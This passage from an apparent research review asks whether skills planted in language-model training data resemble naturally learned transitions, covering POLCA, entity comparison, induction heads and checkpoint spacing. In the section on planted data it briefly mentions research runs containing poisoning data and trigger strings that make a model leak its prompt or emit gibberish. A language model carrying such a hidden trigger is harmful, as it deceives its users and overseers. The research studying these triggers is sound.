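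Suppose the same 3.47 nats come from ten skills instead of one, each with an equal drop of the same width. If the drops are well spaced, the maximum slope is D/(40w), or 0.00043 nats per step, a tenth of the slope for one skill. The spacing determines whether the separate drops are visible. When they are 10w steps apart, the slope between two drops is only about 5% of its peak, and the curve looks like a staircase. When they are 4w steps apart, the slope between drops is about 75% of the peak, so the curve looks like a ramp, and a little noise would hide the steps.

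The covariance detector's signal shrinks even more, because its eigenvalues depend on the square of the drop. If the drop is a tenth as large on the same examples and over the same part of a window, the eigenvalue is a hundredth as large. If that eigenvalue dominates, the spectral heat capacity shrinks by a factor of about 10,000.

But overlap can also strengthen a signal, because a skill that many tokens need lowers the loss on all of them. The eigenvalue is proportional to the number of examples that move together, so a hundred times as many examples would make up for a drop in loss a tenth as large. This helps only if the probe set contains enough of these examples.

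### Splitting the loss by direction

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, designed Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA) for tokens that depend on more than one skill. POLCA measures how much of each token's change in loss comes from the model's movement along each of several directions in weight space. Two skills that affect the same token can then show up as drops in loss along different directions, even if the token's total loss declines smoothly.

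POLCA begins by choosing the directions. At regular intervals during training, it finds the direction in which the average loss curves most sharply, leaving out any directions it has already chosen. Technically this is the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The result is a list of perpendicular directions b. The change in the loss on a token x between two checkpoints is then approximately

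$$L(x;\theta_{t+1}) - L(x;\theta_t) \approx \sum_b \Big[(b\cdot g_x)\,\big(b\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)\big) + h_b(x)\Big]$$

where g_x is the gradient of the token's loss and h_b(x) is an estimated correction for curvature. Without the correction, this is the dot product from the interference formula, split into one piece per direction. If movement along one direction lowers the loss by 0.2 nats while movement along another raises it by 0.2, the total doesn't change, but POLCA registers both.

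POLCA adds up the pieces for each direction over time to give each token a "projected loss" curve. It discards directions along which the average projected loss rises over training, since these are probably oscillations. For each remaining direction, it drops the tokens whose projected loss rises, then groups the rest by the shape of their curves. A token can belong to a different group for each direction, so the method doesn't have to assign it to a single skill.

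### Addition, where carrying is hidden

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a case with known answers. They trained a transformer with 9 million parameters to add pairs of three-digit numbers, and tracked its losses on 1,250 test sums with four-digit answers. Each answer token is in the thousands, hundreds, tens or units position, and some also require a carry. In 457 + 268, for example, the units add to 15, so the model has to carry a 1 into the tens.

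Digit position is the isolated skill, since each token has exactly one position and the loss curves for the four positions are clearly different. Carrying occurs at more than one position, and every token that needs it also needs the ordinary addition for its own column. The researchers grouped tokens by several kinds of curve and looked for the group with the highest homogeneity, their term for the share of carries in a group. They excluded groups made up mostly of carries into the thousands place, because those amount to predicting a 1 as the first digit.

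The table gives the results for the group with the highest homogeneity. Recall is the share of carry tokens that fall in this group, not counting outliers. The last column gives the share of all groups whose curves bend most sharply after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss has flattened out.

| Curves used for grouping | Carry homogeneity | Recall | Groups with late hidden transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
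| Ordinary loss per token | 0.514 | 0.771 | 0% |
| LCA (one parameter at a time) | 0.792 | 0.772 | 1.9% |
| POLCA, random directions | 0.902 | 0.655 | 3.1% |
| POLCA, high-curvature directions | 0.973 | 0.736 | 35.5% |

POLCA extends Loss Change Allocation (LCA), an older method that assigns changes in loss to individual parameters rather than to directions that combine many parameters.

Grouping by ordinary loss largely recovered digit position but not carrying, for which it scored 0.514. If the numbers are random, 45% of tens digits and 49.5% of hundreds digits require a carry, so a group drawn from these tokens without regard to carrying would score almost as high.

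A researcher who used only digit position as her positive control would have concluded that ordinary loss curves were good enough, because she could not have distinguished the weak method from the strong one with that isolated skill. Carrying, the overlapping skill, separated the two methods clearly. It didn't need strange symbols or a special insertion time, only a known answer that the ordinary curves didn't already reveal.

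The exact scores deserve some caution because the researchers chose the token-grouping settings and the method for choosing directions partly for how well they worked on this same arithmetic task. POLCA also had up to 50 directions in which to find its best group, while ordinary loss had only one set of groups. LCA and the random directions had a similar number of chances to POLCA, so they make fairer comparisons. Random directions came fairly close on homogeneity, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from splitting the loss at all. But they found few late transitions, where the high-curvature directions had their clearest advantage.

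Other work on addition supports the idea that a model can learn to carry without a visible drop in loss. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained separate models on ten algorithmic tasks, including binary addition. Simple classifiers could predict some of the carries from a model's activations before its loss began to fall. Removing the carry information from trained models reduced accuracy by 41 percentage points on 16-bit numbers and by 75 points on 64-bit numbers. Each model learned only one task, so even an isolated task can contain several skills, and a detector that relies on loss may detect only the last one learned.

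### English text, where nobody has the answers

Kangaslahti and colleagues then applied POLCA to a model with 40 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. They followed 12,600 test tokens along 30 directions and discarded four directions along which the average loss rose. In 22 of the remaining 26, at least one group had a simple grammatical description. One such group consisted of places where the model predicts "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the projected losses moved in opposite ways for a group of appositives, which rename the noun before them, and a group of similar noun phrases, such as items in a list.

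Many of these groups had abrupt changes in projected loss while their ordinary loss stayed smooth. Grouping by ordinary loss revealed transitions only very early in training and only one skill, continuing multi-token nouns.

The researchers had no list of what the English model had learned, so they had to label the groups afterwards. A program tagged the part of speech of each token and of the three before it. A group got an automatic label if one or two tags at some position covered at least 70% of its members. The researchers then read the ten most typical examples and refined the label by hand.

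This procedure can show that a group is coherent, but it can't show whether the model acquired the described skill at the time of the drop, or which skills POLCA missed. Some groups might also get a label by chance, since a few parts of speech are very common in English. Comparing them with random groups of the same size would show how often that happens. The addition results are a reason to take the English groups seriously, but carrying is one skill in a task with simple rules, so the high score there doesn't guarantee that POLCA works as well on grammar.

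Both models are also very small, with three layers each. Finding the high-curvature directions takes a lot of compute, and the method needs frequent checkpoints. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured losses every 20 steps in the addition run and every 200 in the English run. At Pythia's usual spacing of 1,000 steps, the 10,000-step addition run would have only ten regular checkpoints.

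## Clean objectives: are planted transitions larger and sharper than natural ones?

A model that has learned the lookup table can be almost certain of every answer, which ordinary text seldom allows. After "She put the keys on the", even a perfect model of English would divide its probability among "table", "counter", "shelf" and many other words. According to the objection, this makes planted transitions larger and sharper than natural ones. Size is how far the loss falls, and sharpness is how few training steps the fall takes, so a large transition can be gradual (5 nats over 100,000 steps, for example) and a small one can be sharp (0.05 nats over 100 steps).

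### How far a loss can fall

The average loss of a language model has a floor that no amount of training can remove. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, write the loss as

$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}_x\,H(p_x) + \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p_x\,\|\,q_x)$$

where pₓ is the true distribution of the next token in context x and qₓ is the model's prediction. The entropy H(pₓ) measures how unpredictable the next token really is. The KL divergence is the extra loss that comes from the gap between the prediction and the truth, and training can only reduce this part. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted curves to the losses of models of many sizes on web text from August 2026. They put the floor at about 0.317 nats per byte, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 1.3 nats per token.

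*Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), a study of models that generate particle-physics data, uses the term "learnable window" for the loss of a uniform guess (ln V for a vocabulary of V tokens) minus the entropy, which is the lowest achievable loss. The window is widest when the context fully determines the next token, because the entropy is then zero. For a lookup answer, the window is the 3.47 nats that remain once the model has learned the format.

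Adding noise to a rule narrows the window less than one might expect. Suppose the researcher replaces a fifth of the lookup answers with symbols drawn at random from the 32. The best possible model then assigns a probability of about 0.81 to the table's answer and about 0.006 to each other symbol, for an average loss of 1.16 nats. The window is still 2.31 nats, two-thirds of its original size.

The number of plausible alternatives can matter more. English grammar almost completely determines whether "are" or "is" follows "The keys to the cabinet". But if a model already splits its probability evenly between those two words, learning agreement can lower its loss by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that Pythia models and OLMo3, from another family of open models, ended up giving the right form of a word about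 30 to 35 times the probability of the wrong one. With only two candidates, that would mean a final loss of about 0.03 nats and a total fall of 0.66. The loss on a lookup answer falls about five times as far. The eigenvalue in Hennick and Corlouer's detector depends on the square of the fall, so with the same number of examples it would be about 28 times larger for the lookup answer.

Some natural tokens have a certain answer and many alternatives. Baherwani and colleagues gave Pythia models a repeated series of numbers, where only one continuation fits the pattern. The probability of the right token stayed very small until the model gained the ability, then jumped between consecutive checkpoints. The model had learned this from ordinary text, so a large fall in loss on particular tokens is not unique to planted data.

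### How many tokens a detector needs

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A planted skill affects 0.1% of tokens and lowers their loss by 5 nats, while a natural skill affects 10% of tokens and lowers theirs by 0.05. Both lower the total loss by 0.005 nats. Suppose also that the change in loss between two checkpoints varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 2 nats. The average change over n tokens then has a standard error of 2/√n. To detect a change at three standard errors, the researcher needs

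$$n = \left(\frac{3 \times 2}{\text{change}}\right)^2$$

For the planted skill this gives (6/5)² = 1.44, so two tokens are enough. For the natural skill it gives (6/0.05)², or 14,400 tokens.

These figures are rough. A standard error means little with two tokens, and tokens from the same document tend to change together, so the natural skill would need more than 14,400 tokens. Even a much larger number would be practical, though. In a test set of 10 million tokens, the size Michaud and colleagues used, the natural skill would affect a million. The standard error on those would be 0.002 nats, so the fall of 0.05 nats would be 25 standard errors.

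The harder problem is knowing which tokens to average. A detector that uses only the total loss has to find a change of 0.005 nats in both cases. If the standard deviation is again 2, it needs 1.44 million tokens for either skill, so the planted skill is no easier to detect. It becomes easier to detect when the detector can single out the affected tokens.

The covariance detector falls between these extremes because it doesn't need labels but favours concentrated changes. In a random probe set of 100,000 tokens, 100 would belong to the planted skill and 10,000 to the natural one. If the loss on each skill fell steadily over one window, the planted skill would produce an eigenvalue of about 208 and the natural skill one of about 2. The planted signal would be 100 times larger even though the two skills contributed equally to the total loss. The objection about size therefore holds for this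 detector unless the researcher makes the planted fall as small as the natural ones she wants to find.

### Induction heads from synthetic and natural examples

Most comparisons between planted and natural transitions change the skill as well as the data. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) kept the skill the same in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. They fed both synthetic and natural examples to induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. To score a head, they gave the model a random sequence twice in a row and averaged the attention that each token in the second copy paid to the token that followed its earlier occurrence.

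They first had to find out which training examples build these heads. For this they used influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example had slightly more weight:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla L(z)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla f$$

L(z) is the loss on example z, f measures how strongly the head promotes the token to be copied, and H here is the Hessian of the loss. All derivatives are taken with respect to that head's parameters only. A positive score means that giving the example more weight should strengthen the copying.

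Chen and colleagues retrained the four smallest Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, because the public checkpoints were too far apart to capture the transition. For the 14-million-parameter model, they scored all 1,024,000 training examples from steps 1,000 to 1,999 and selected the 100,000 with the highest scores. Many of these contained highly repetitive text, such as XML, LaTeX, program code and meaningless strings like "AczgAczgAczg".

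The team then tested whether the scores reflected real effects. When they repeated a training run but ignored the gradients from the influential examples, the heads formed later or more weakly. Duplicating the same examples made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating equal numbers of random examples had almost no effect. The heads eventually reached similar scores under every intervention, so no small set of examples was indispensable.

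The top 10% of examples carried up to half of the total influence, but they were spread evenly over training. No burst of repetitive text preceded the sudden rise in copying. When Chen and colleagues replaced the influential examples in steps 1,400 to 1,500, influential examples from any other stage of training worked better than random ones. The heads kept developing even when the researchers ignored 95% of the examples in the window. They conclude that the model steadily accumulates what it needs and that the transition follows once it has processed enough tokens. A natural transition can therefore be abrupt without the sudden change in the data that occurs when a skill is planted.

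The team gave the 2,000 most influential examples to a language model, DeepSeek-V3, which extracted about 900 structural patterns and wrote programs to generate synthetic text from them. They compared this text with natural high-influence examples and random ones in 25 training runs of the 14-million-parameter model. One run was a baseline, and the others covered every combination of the three kinds of data, four quantities (12,500, 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 examples) and two schedules (all at once after step 900, or spread over steps 900 to 1,400). Each step uses 1,024 examples, so the smallest quantity equals about 12 steps of training data and the largest about 98.

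At 12,500 and 25,000 examples, the synthetic data produced a faster and sharper transition than the natural data, but at 100,000 the natural data did better. Chen and colleagues suggest that each synthetic example is a perfect instance of the structure, while natural examples contain noise, but that the 900 synthetic patterns become redundant in large quantities. Spreading the examples out always worked better for natural data, whereas the better schedule for synthetic data depended on the quantity.

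The results at small doses support the objection, because cleaner examples of the same skill sharpened its transition. The experiment probably understates the difference between synthetic and ordinary text, since its natural examples were already the most influential in the corpus. But clean data changed how quickly the model acquired a mechanism it would have acquired anyway. The synthetic examples arrived shortly before the heads would normally have formed, and they imitated patterns already in the corpus. A lookup table has no such support from the surrounding text, so its transition could differ from a natural one in ways this experiment can't show.

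### A planted comparison task at four densities

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) planted a skill in ordinary words and then looked for the same sequence of changes in larger models trained only on natural text. The task was to choose between two entities, as in "among the two countries France and Brazil, the larger country is". A model can answer such questions without knowing anything about area, for example by choosing the country it has seen more often or by always choosing the one that comes first in the question.

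The main experiments used models with 163 million parameters, trained for two passes over about a billion tokens. These models were too small to learn the task from natural text alone, so the researchers added comparison sentences with the right answers. The planted share was 0%, 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. They trained three models with different random seeds at each level and saved a checkpoint every 200 steps.

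At each checkpoint, Chan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with three features to predict which of two countries the language model would choose. The frequency feature was the log ratio of how often the two countries had occurred in training so far, and the value feature was the log ratio of their true areas. The position feature was the regression's constant term. Because the test included every pair in both orders, this term captured any preference for the first or last country named. The researchers then removed one feature at a time and measured how much worse the regression's predictions became. The language model was in its frequency phase if removing the frequency feature worsened the predictions most.

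| Planted share | Frequency phase | Position phase | Correct-answer phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Peaks at step 200, fades by step 1,000 | Lasts until training ends | Never appears |
| 0.01% | Same | Lasts until training ends | Never appears |
| 0.1% | Same | Short | Begins at about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Same | Absent | Begins within the first 1,000 steps |

The frequency and position phases both appeared in models with no planted data, and the frequency phase barely depended on the planted share. Only the correct-answer phase required planted data, and it appeared only above some threshold share. At a planted share of 0.1%, it developed gradually from about step 2,500 in a run of 7,560 steps, even though each question had a single correct answer.

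The planted sentences covered the test pairs, so the models might have memorised the comparisons. To check this, the researchers trained another model at a planted share of 1% but left out a random fifth of the country pairs. The value feature became about as important on the 4,644 omitted pairs as on the pairs included in training.

They also varied how often each country occurred. Natural text follows a Zipfian distribution, in which a few names are very common and most are rare. In the small models' ordinary mixture, the most frequent country was mentioned about 6,800 times as often as the least frequent. The researchers built a second natural corpus and a second set of planted sentences in which countries occurred about equally often, then tried all four combinations of corpus and planted sentences at a planted share of 0.1%.

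The frequency phase was strong with Zipfian natural text, whichever planted sentences were used. It was much weaker with uniform natural text, and it nearly disappeared when the planted sentences were uniform too. The correct-answer phase was earliest and strongest in that last case. In a task about people's birth years, the planted sentences had more effect on the frequency phase, probably because ordinary text mentions most of these people so rarely. Giving every entity in a planted task the same frequency may therefore remove a stage that natural learning would include. Chan and colleagues caution that choosing documents to equalise how often countries appear also changes the topics in the corpus, so frequency may not explain the whole difference.

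### The same task in models trained on natural text

Chan and colleagues applied the same regression to 26 checkpoints from each of four OLMo-2 models (1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters), none of which had received planted comparisons. On country area, all four models went through a frequency phase and then a position phase. The two smaller models stayed in the position phase. The 13-billion-parameter model moved on to the correct answer at about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model at about 400 billion.

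The next experiment tested the largest model on nine comparison tasks, each in two directions, such as asking for the larger or the smaller country. At the earliest checkpoint, after 9 billion tokens, the frequency feature was the most important in 15 of the 18 versions. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller or earlier item, where choosing the more familiar name is usually wrong. So the model was relying on frequency rather than on partial knowledge of the facts. The model skipped some phases on some tasks, but the phases that appeared largely kept the same order.

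This is good evidence that a small planted experiment can predict something about natural learning. The phases occurred in the same order in a model about 200 times as large, with no planted data and a much longer training run. However, the evidence at the larger scale is observational, since nobody retrained the OLMo-2 models with different country frequencies.

The same study also supports the objection. At a planted share of 1%, the small models went straight from answering by frequency to answering correctly. Testing a detector on that run would not show whether it could recognise the change from answering by position to answering correctly, which is the change that occurred in the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models. The 0.1% run is a much better imitation, even though it uses the same sentences and has the same clean answers. The amount of planted data therefore made the 1% run unrealistic.

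The natural transition was also slow by some measures. The 32-billion-parameter model answered 60% of the comparisons correctly at about 200 billion tokens, 73% at 400 billion and 82% at 700 billion. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a detector that tracked only accuracy would have missed the change almost completely. Accuracy was 66.7% after 9 billion tokens and 68.2% after 1 trillion, although the model relied on frequency at the earlier point and was starting to use the countries' areas at the later one. Frequency predicts area fairly well because larger countries tend to be mentioned more often.

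### Are natural gains smooth?

Grammar provides clear counterexamples to the strict reading of the objection's third premise, that natural gains involve no transitions at all. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) tracked how often open models preferred the right verb form for a subject. Pythia-1B went from near chance, about 50%, to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, a little over 1% of its training run. A smaller bend in the curve at 1 billion tokens suggests that the model learned agreement with irregular plurals before agreement across a distracting clause between subject and verb.

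*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) reports similarly rapid changes inside Pythia and GPT-2 models trained on ordinary text. A measure of induction heads rose suddenly before the models got better at using earlier context, and a measure of syntactic attention, where a head links each word to the word it depends on grammatically, rose suddenly before they got better at grammar.

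Baherwani and colleagues tested whether such a jump reflects a change in the model's internal structure. They took the last checkpoint before a model could complete a pattern and the first one after, then ran the earlier checkpoint with the attention patterns of up to 16 heads copied from the later one. This recovered most of the missing performance, and copying more heads recovered more of it. The ability depended on several heads that had learned complementary patterns between the two checkpoints, so the jump was not just an effect of how the researchers scored the answers.

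Other natural gains are less abrupt. In OLMo-1B, Bayazit and colleagues found that agreement improved in stages, with changes at 2 billion and 4 billion tokens and a final consolidation near 33 billion. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) reports both abrupt and gradual gains in a single run. Features that depend on one word, such as whether an adjective is positive or negative, abruptly became readable from the model's activations, while syntax and features that depend on several words together emerged gradually. The paper suggests that a model can pick up a single-word distinction as soon as it has enough examples, but takes longer to learn to combine information from several positions. This hypothesis is based on four curves from one model.

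These findings partly conflict. Agreement is part of syntax, and it rose quickly in Pythia-1B, while the syntax curve in the other study was gradual. The two studies used different models, and one compared the probabilities of sentences' continuations while the other tried to read a property from activations. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) reports a similar disagreement. It measured models' predictions about the arguments of verbs directly and found distinct stages, while earlier work that used subject–verb agreement as a proxy had found gradual, parallel learning.

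*What do Language Models Learn and When?* covers many more skills but is less informative about sharpness. It proposes the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, that models acquire skills in a stable order, generally learning simple skills before the tasks that combine them. Its 91 tasks ranged from copying and plurals to translation and arithmetic, and some chained others together, such as translating a word and then writing it in capitals. The study considered a task to have emerged at the first checkpoint where a model's accuracy passed a fixed threshold.

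The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs. In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task emerged no earlier than its component tasks. But the study was designed to measure order rather than sharpness, and its checkpoints were tens of billions of tokens apart, so Pythia-1B's whole rise in agreement would fit between two of them. Using a threshold also gives every acquired skill a single point of emergence, even if the skill improves slowly throughout training. The study is therefore good evidence that natural gains have a reproducible order, but it can't show how many of them are abrupt.

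Clean objectives do not guarantee sharp transitions. Baherwani and colleagues trained models on cellular automata, rows of cells in which a fixed, noiseless rule determines each cell's next value from a few neighbouring cells. The loss fell smoothly when the rows were short, but the fall became abrupt as the rows got longer and each batch contained fewer of them. When the researchers steered the model's attention towards the right cells, it learned even a 512-cell version almost at once. The delay before the loss fell came largely from the difficulty of finding which earlier tokens mattered. Natural skills can involve the same difficulty, whether or not their answers are certain.

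### Metrics, axes and checkpoints

Some of the apparent difference in sharpness depends on how researchers measure a gain. Suppose the loss on one token falls in a straight line from 7 nats to 0. The probability of that token starts at about 0.001, stays below one half for the first 90% of the time, and rises to 1 in the last 10%, so a plot of probability would show a late surge even though the loss fell steadily. Accuracy on a single answer is even more abrupt, because the answer changes from wrong to right at one moment. Requiring a whole sequence to be correct also makes a gain look sharper. If a model has to get eight tokens right and its chance on each, independently, rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of getting them all right rises from 17% to 66%.

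Averaging over examples makes a transition look more gradual, just as averaging over skills does. Baherwani and colleagues mostly tested one prompt at a time because a model's emergence times varied slightly between prompts. Comparing a planted skill on one question with a natural skill averaged over thousands of sentences makes the planted skill look sharper, even if the two are equally sharp on individual examples.

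How a transition is dated also matters. Aoyama and Wilcox note that earlier work on syntactic attention looked for the point where a score's slope increases most, but they used the first checkpoint above a fixed threshold because small fluctuations affect it less. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, the average rank correlation between models was 0.79 or 0.86 with fixed accuracy thresholds, depending on the exact rule. It fell to 0.53 or 0.50 with thresholds set at a fraction of each model's own best score. A weak model can reach half of its own best score early without being able to do the task.

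How wide a transition looks depends on the horizontal axis. Pythia-1B's rise in agreement takes up a little over 1% of the run on a linear axis, but nearly 30% on a logarithmic axis that starts at the first training step, because it lasts from 128 million to 4 billion tokens, about five of the run's 17 doublings. Whether the axis counts tokens or steps can also change how early and narrow a transition looks. Aoyama and Wilcox trained GPT-2 models with several batch sizes and found that the timing of transitions depended on the number of parameter updates as well as the number of tokens.

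Barez and colleagues point out that behaviour and internal structure can change at different times, and that one can change more abruptly than the other. In OLMo-1B, agreement accuracy had mostly levelled off by 33 billion tokens, but the activations that Bayazit and colleagues measured kept changing until 3 trillion. A detector that reads activations could correctly raise an alarm during that period, even though the test scores barely changed.

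Checkpoint spacing limits how sharp a transition can appear. The induction heads in Chen and colleagues' 14-million-parameter model formed mainly between steps 1,200 and 2,000. This looks like a single jump at the 1,000-step spacing of Pythia's public checkpoints, but denser checkpoints show it spread over 800 steps. The planted retrieval skill in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* took about 600 steps to go from 5% to 92% accuracy. The comparison is loose because the two experiments differ in their models, batches and measures, but it gives no sign that the planted transition was much sharper.

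Wide spacing between checkpoints can also hide a transition completely. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* found that Pythia's knowledge of word forms was flat at first, began to rise before 100 million tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. OLMo3 seemed to follow the same course, but its released checkpoints began too late to show the start of the rise. Aoyama and Wilcox left out the BLOOM model family because its available checkpoints probably all came after the transition.

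The entity comparison study shows how widely spaced checkpoints can create a false difference between planted and natural cases. The frequency phase seemed weaker in the OLMo-2 models than in the small models with planted data. But the small models had a checkpoint every 200 steps, while the first public OLMo-2 checkpoint came at step 1,000, after several billion tokens. When Chan and colleagues reran the first 1,000 steps of the 1-billion-parameter model, the frequency phase was already present at step 200 on most of the nine tasks. On the country area task, the importance of frequency peaked at step 400 and had fallen by more than a quarter by step 1,000.

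## Whether planted data disturbs the rest of the run

A researcher who plants a skill wants everything else in the run to happen as it would have happened anyway. If the planted examples delay the model's learning of grammar, for instance, she might mistake a side effect of the planting for the normal course of training. Planted data could disturb a run in four ways:

- The model could get worse in general, with a higher loss on ordinary text and lower scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).
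- The planted skill and ordinary text could compete for the model's limited capacity, so that it learns less of one or the other.
- The planted skill could help or hinder related natural abilities, or depend on them.
- The sudden change in the training data could produce an alarm by itself, whether or not the model learns the skill.

### The jolt at insertion

If a detector reads the training loss, its input changes at insertion even if the model stays exactly the same. When a fraction s of the tokens starts to come from a new source, the average loss changes at once by

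$$\Delta L = s\,(L_{\text{planted}} - L_{\text{ordinary}})$$

For the lookup table, s is 0.001 and the loss on the reserved symbols can be about 18.4 nats at insertion. If the loss on ordinary text is 2.6 nats, the average loss rises by about 0.016 nats. Learning the table later lowers the average by less than 0.001 nats, so the jump from the data switch is roughly 18 times as large as the planted transition.

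The same effect occurs in real training runs. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two public models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens that included book passages and synthetic poisoning data planted for later research. The developers also changed the data mixture several times. Training was stable throughout, but the loss jumped at these changes because some mixtures are easier to predict than others. At 13.5 trillion tokens, they changed the mixture and began to lower the learning rate at the same time, so an alarm at that point would have at least two possible causes besides a new ability.

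The researcher can avoid this problem by measuring the loss on a fixed set of examples, as Hennick and Corlouer's detector does. But the switch can also affect the model itself, through the optimiser. Adam, a very common optimiser, keeps a running average m of each parameter's gradient and a running average v of its square. It then moves the parameter by the learning rate times m/√v. Suppose a parameter's gradient is almost zero until insertion and constant afterwards. After k steps the ratio is

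$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}} = \frac{1-\beta_1^{\,k}}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^{\,k}}}$$

The settings β₁ and β₂ determine how quickly the two averages forget old gradients. With Adam's default values, 0.9 and 0.999, the ratio climbs to about 6.6 after 12 steps before it falls back towards 1. With a β₂ of 0.95, which is common in language-model training, it never exceeds about 1.1. The same insertion could therefore disturb one run and hardly affect another. Bordt and Pawelczyk, who add data to a half-trained model, warn that pretraining is not robust to sudden shifts in the data, and note that the optimiser continues from its saved state without a warm-up.

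The response to new data can also take a while to peak. In one experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced entire batches at set points in training and tracked the loss on those batches. The loss was lowest about 25 steps after the model trained on them, and Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that the running average m causes this delay. So an alarm a few dozen steps after insertion may still be a response to the switch in data.

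A sham insertion can show whether an alarm comes from the switch in data or from learning the planted table. The researcher trains another run with the same symbols, format, planted share and insertion time, but draws a new random answer for each example, so the model can learn the format but has no table to learn. If the detector gives the same alarm in both runs, the alarm isn't evidence that it found the table. She could instead avoid the switch by spreading the planted examples evenly over the whole run, but then she would have no period before insertion to check for false alarms.

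### Ten experiments in one run

The best evidence that planted data can leave a run almost unchanged comes from Bordt and Pawelczyk's ten-experiment run, which included the rare-token canaries. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, for 100,000 steps on 210 billion tokens, of which the experiments altered 3.7 billion (1.8%). Besides the canaries, they added descriptions of fictional people and places, school mathematics problems, answers to benchmark questions, repeated news articles, and trigger strings that make the model leak its prompt or produce gibberish. In one experiment they added random noise to the embeddings of some training text instead of changing its words.

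Bordt and Pawelczyk compared their model with the original OLMo-2-1B. Both models started from the same random parameters and, apart from the experimental changes, trained on the same batches in the same order. Their learning rates also matched for the first 90,000 steps. Bordt and Pawelczyk then lowered the learning rate to zero over the last 10,000 steps of their run, and did the same from the original model's checkpoint at step 90,000.

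The final loss on held-out text was 2.6100 with the experiments and 2.6088 without them. On 10,000 benchmark questions that no experiment had touched, accuracy was 55.15% with the experiments and 55.51% without them. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The two training-loss curves rose and fell together from batch to batch, even after 70% of training. In a check of the first ten steps, shuffling the training data seemed to change the loss more than adding the experiments did.

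The intervention was smaller than the 1.8% figure suggests. About 2.6 billion of the altered tokens were ordinary text that replaced other ordinary text from the same corpus. Only about 1.15 billion, or 0.55% of the run, came from other sources or contained unusual strings or noise. Most of the experimental data was spread evenly over training, so the close match is weak evidence about what happens when planted data arrives suddenly.

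The mathematics experiment shows how a planted skill can depend on natural ones. The planted problems made up 0.09% of the training data, and each took one to ten steps of arithmetic. The model trained on these problems got 99.6% of new one-step problems right. The original model, which was not trained on them, still got 39.2% right, compared with 4.3% for random guessing, so ordinary text had already taught it part of the skill. If planted data slowed the learning of basic arithmetic or reading, it could also slow the learning of the planted skill.

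### Testing whether experiments affect each other

Ten experiments can share a run only if they don't change each other's results. Bordt and Pawelczyk define experiments as independent when

$$Y_i^{\{i\}} \overset{d}{=} Y_i^{\{i\}\cup T}\quad\text{for every experiment } i \text{ and every set } T \text{ of the others}$$

Y is the measured outcome of experiment i, the superscript lists the experiments included in the run, and the d means the two sides have the same probability distribution. For example, the result of the mathematics experiment should have the same distribution whether or not the run also contains canaries, news articles or any combination of the other experiments.

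Ten experiments have 1,024 possible combinations, too many to train a model on each, so Bordt and Pawelczyk devised a test that needs less compute. They trained an existing OLMo-2-1B checkpoint from step 100,000 for another 100 steps, with data from one experiment making up about 1% of the tokens, and then measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeated this for each experiment in turn and once with all of them together. They counted an effect as significant if it was larger than the full spread of that score over 2,000 steps of ordinary training.

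They first tried the test on benchmarks, where they expected to find dependence. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. Many other pairs of benchmarks also affected each other. The same test found no significant effects between the experiments, including at a later checkpoint and in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They had to leave out one experiment, which removed certain texts from all of training, because 100 extra steps cannot undo what a checkpoint has already learned.

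They also varied the amount of inserted data. At 0.001% of tokens, it generally had no measurable effect. At 0.1%, the mathematics data raised accuracy on the simplest problems by about 20 points, while unrelated scores stayed within their normal range. At 5%, the loss on ordinary text rose slightly. These results suggest that a skill like the lookup table, planted at 0.1%, is unlikely to disturb the rest of the run.

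The test has limits as a check on planted skills. In 100 steps it can detect quick interactions but not ones that build up over tens of thousands of steps. It checks experiments mainly in pairs and reduces each one to a single score. It also judges independence by how experiments turn out, while a transition detector is meant to find when something happened. Two runs could end with equal scores even though the model learned the skill 10,000 steps later in one of them.

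### Hubble's standard and perturbed models

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of models to study memorisation. Each pair has a standard model, trained only on a filtered web corpus, and a perturbed model, trained the same way but with book passages, biographies, chats and test questions added. The models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The added text totals 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger. Some of the added texts appeared once and others up to 256 times.

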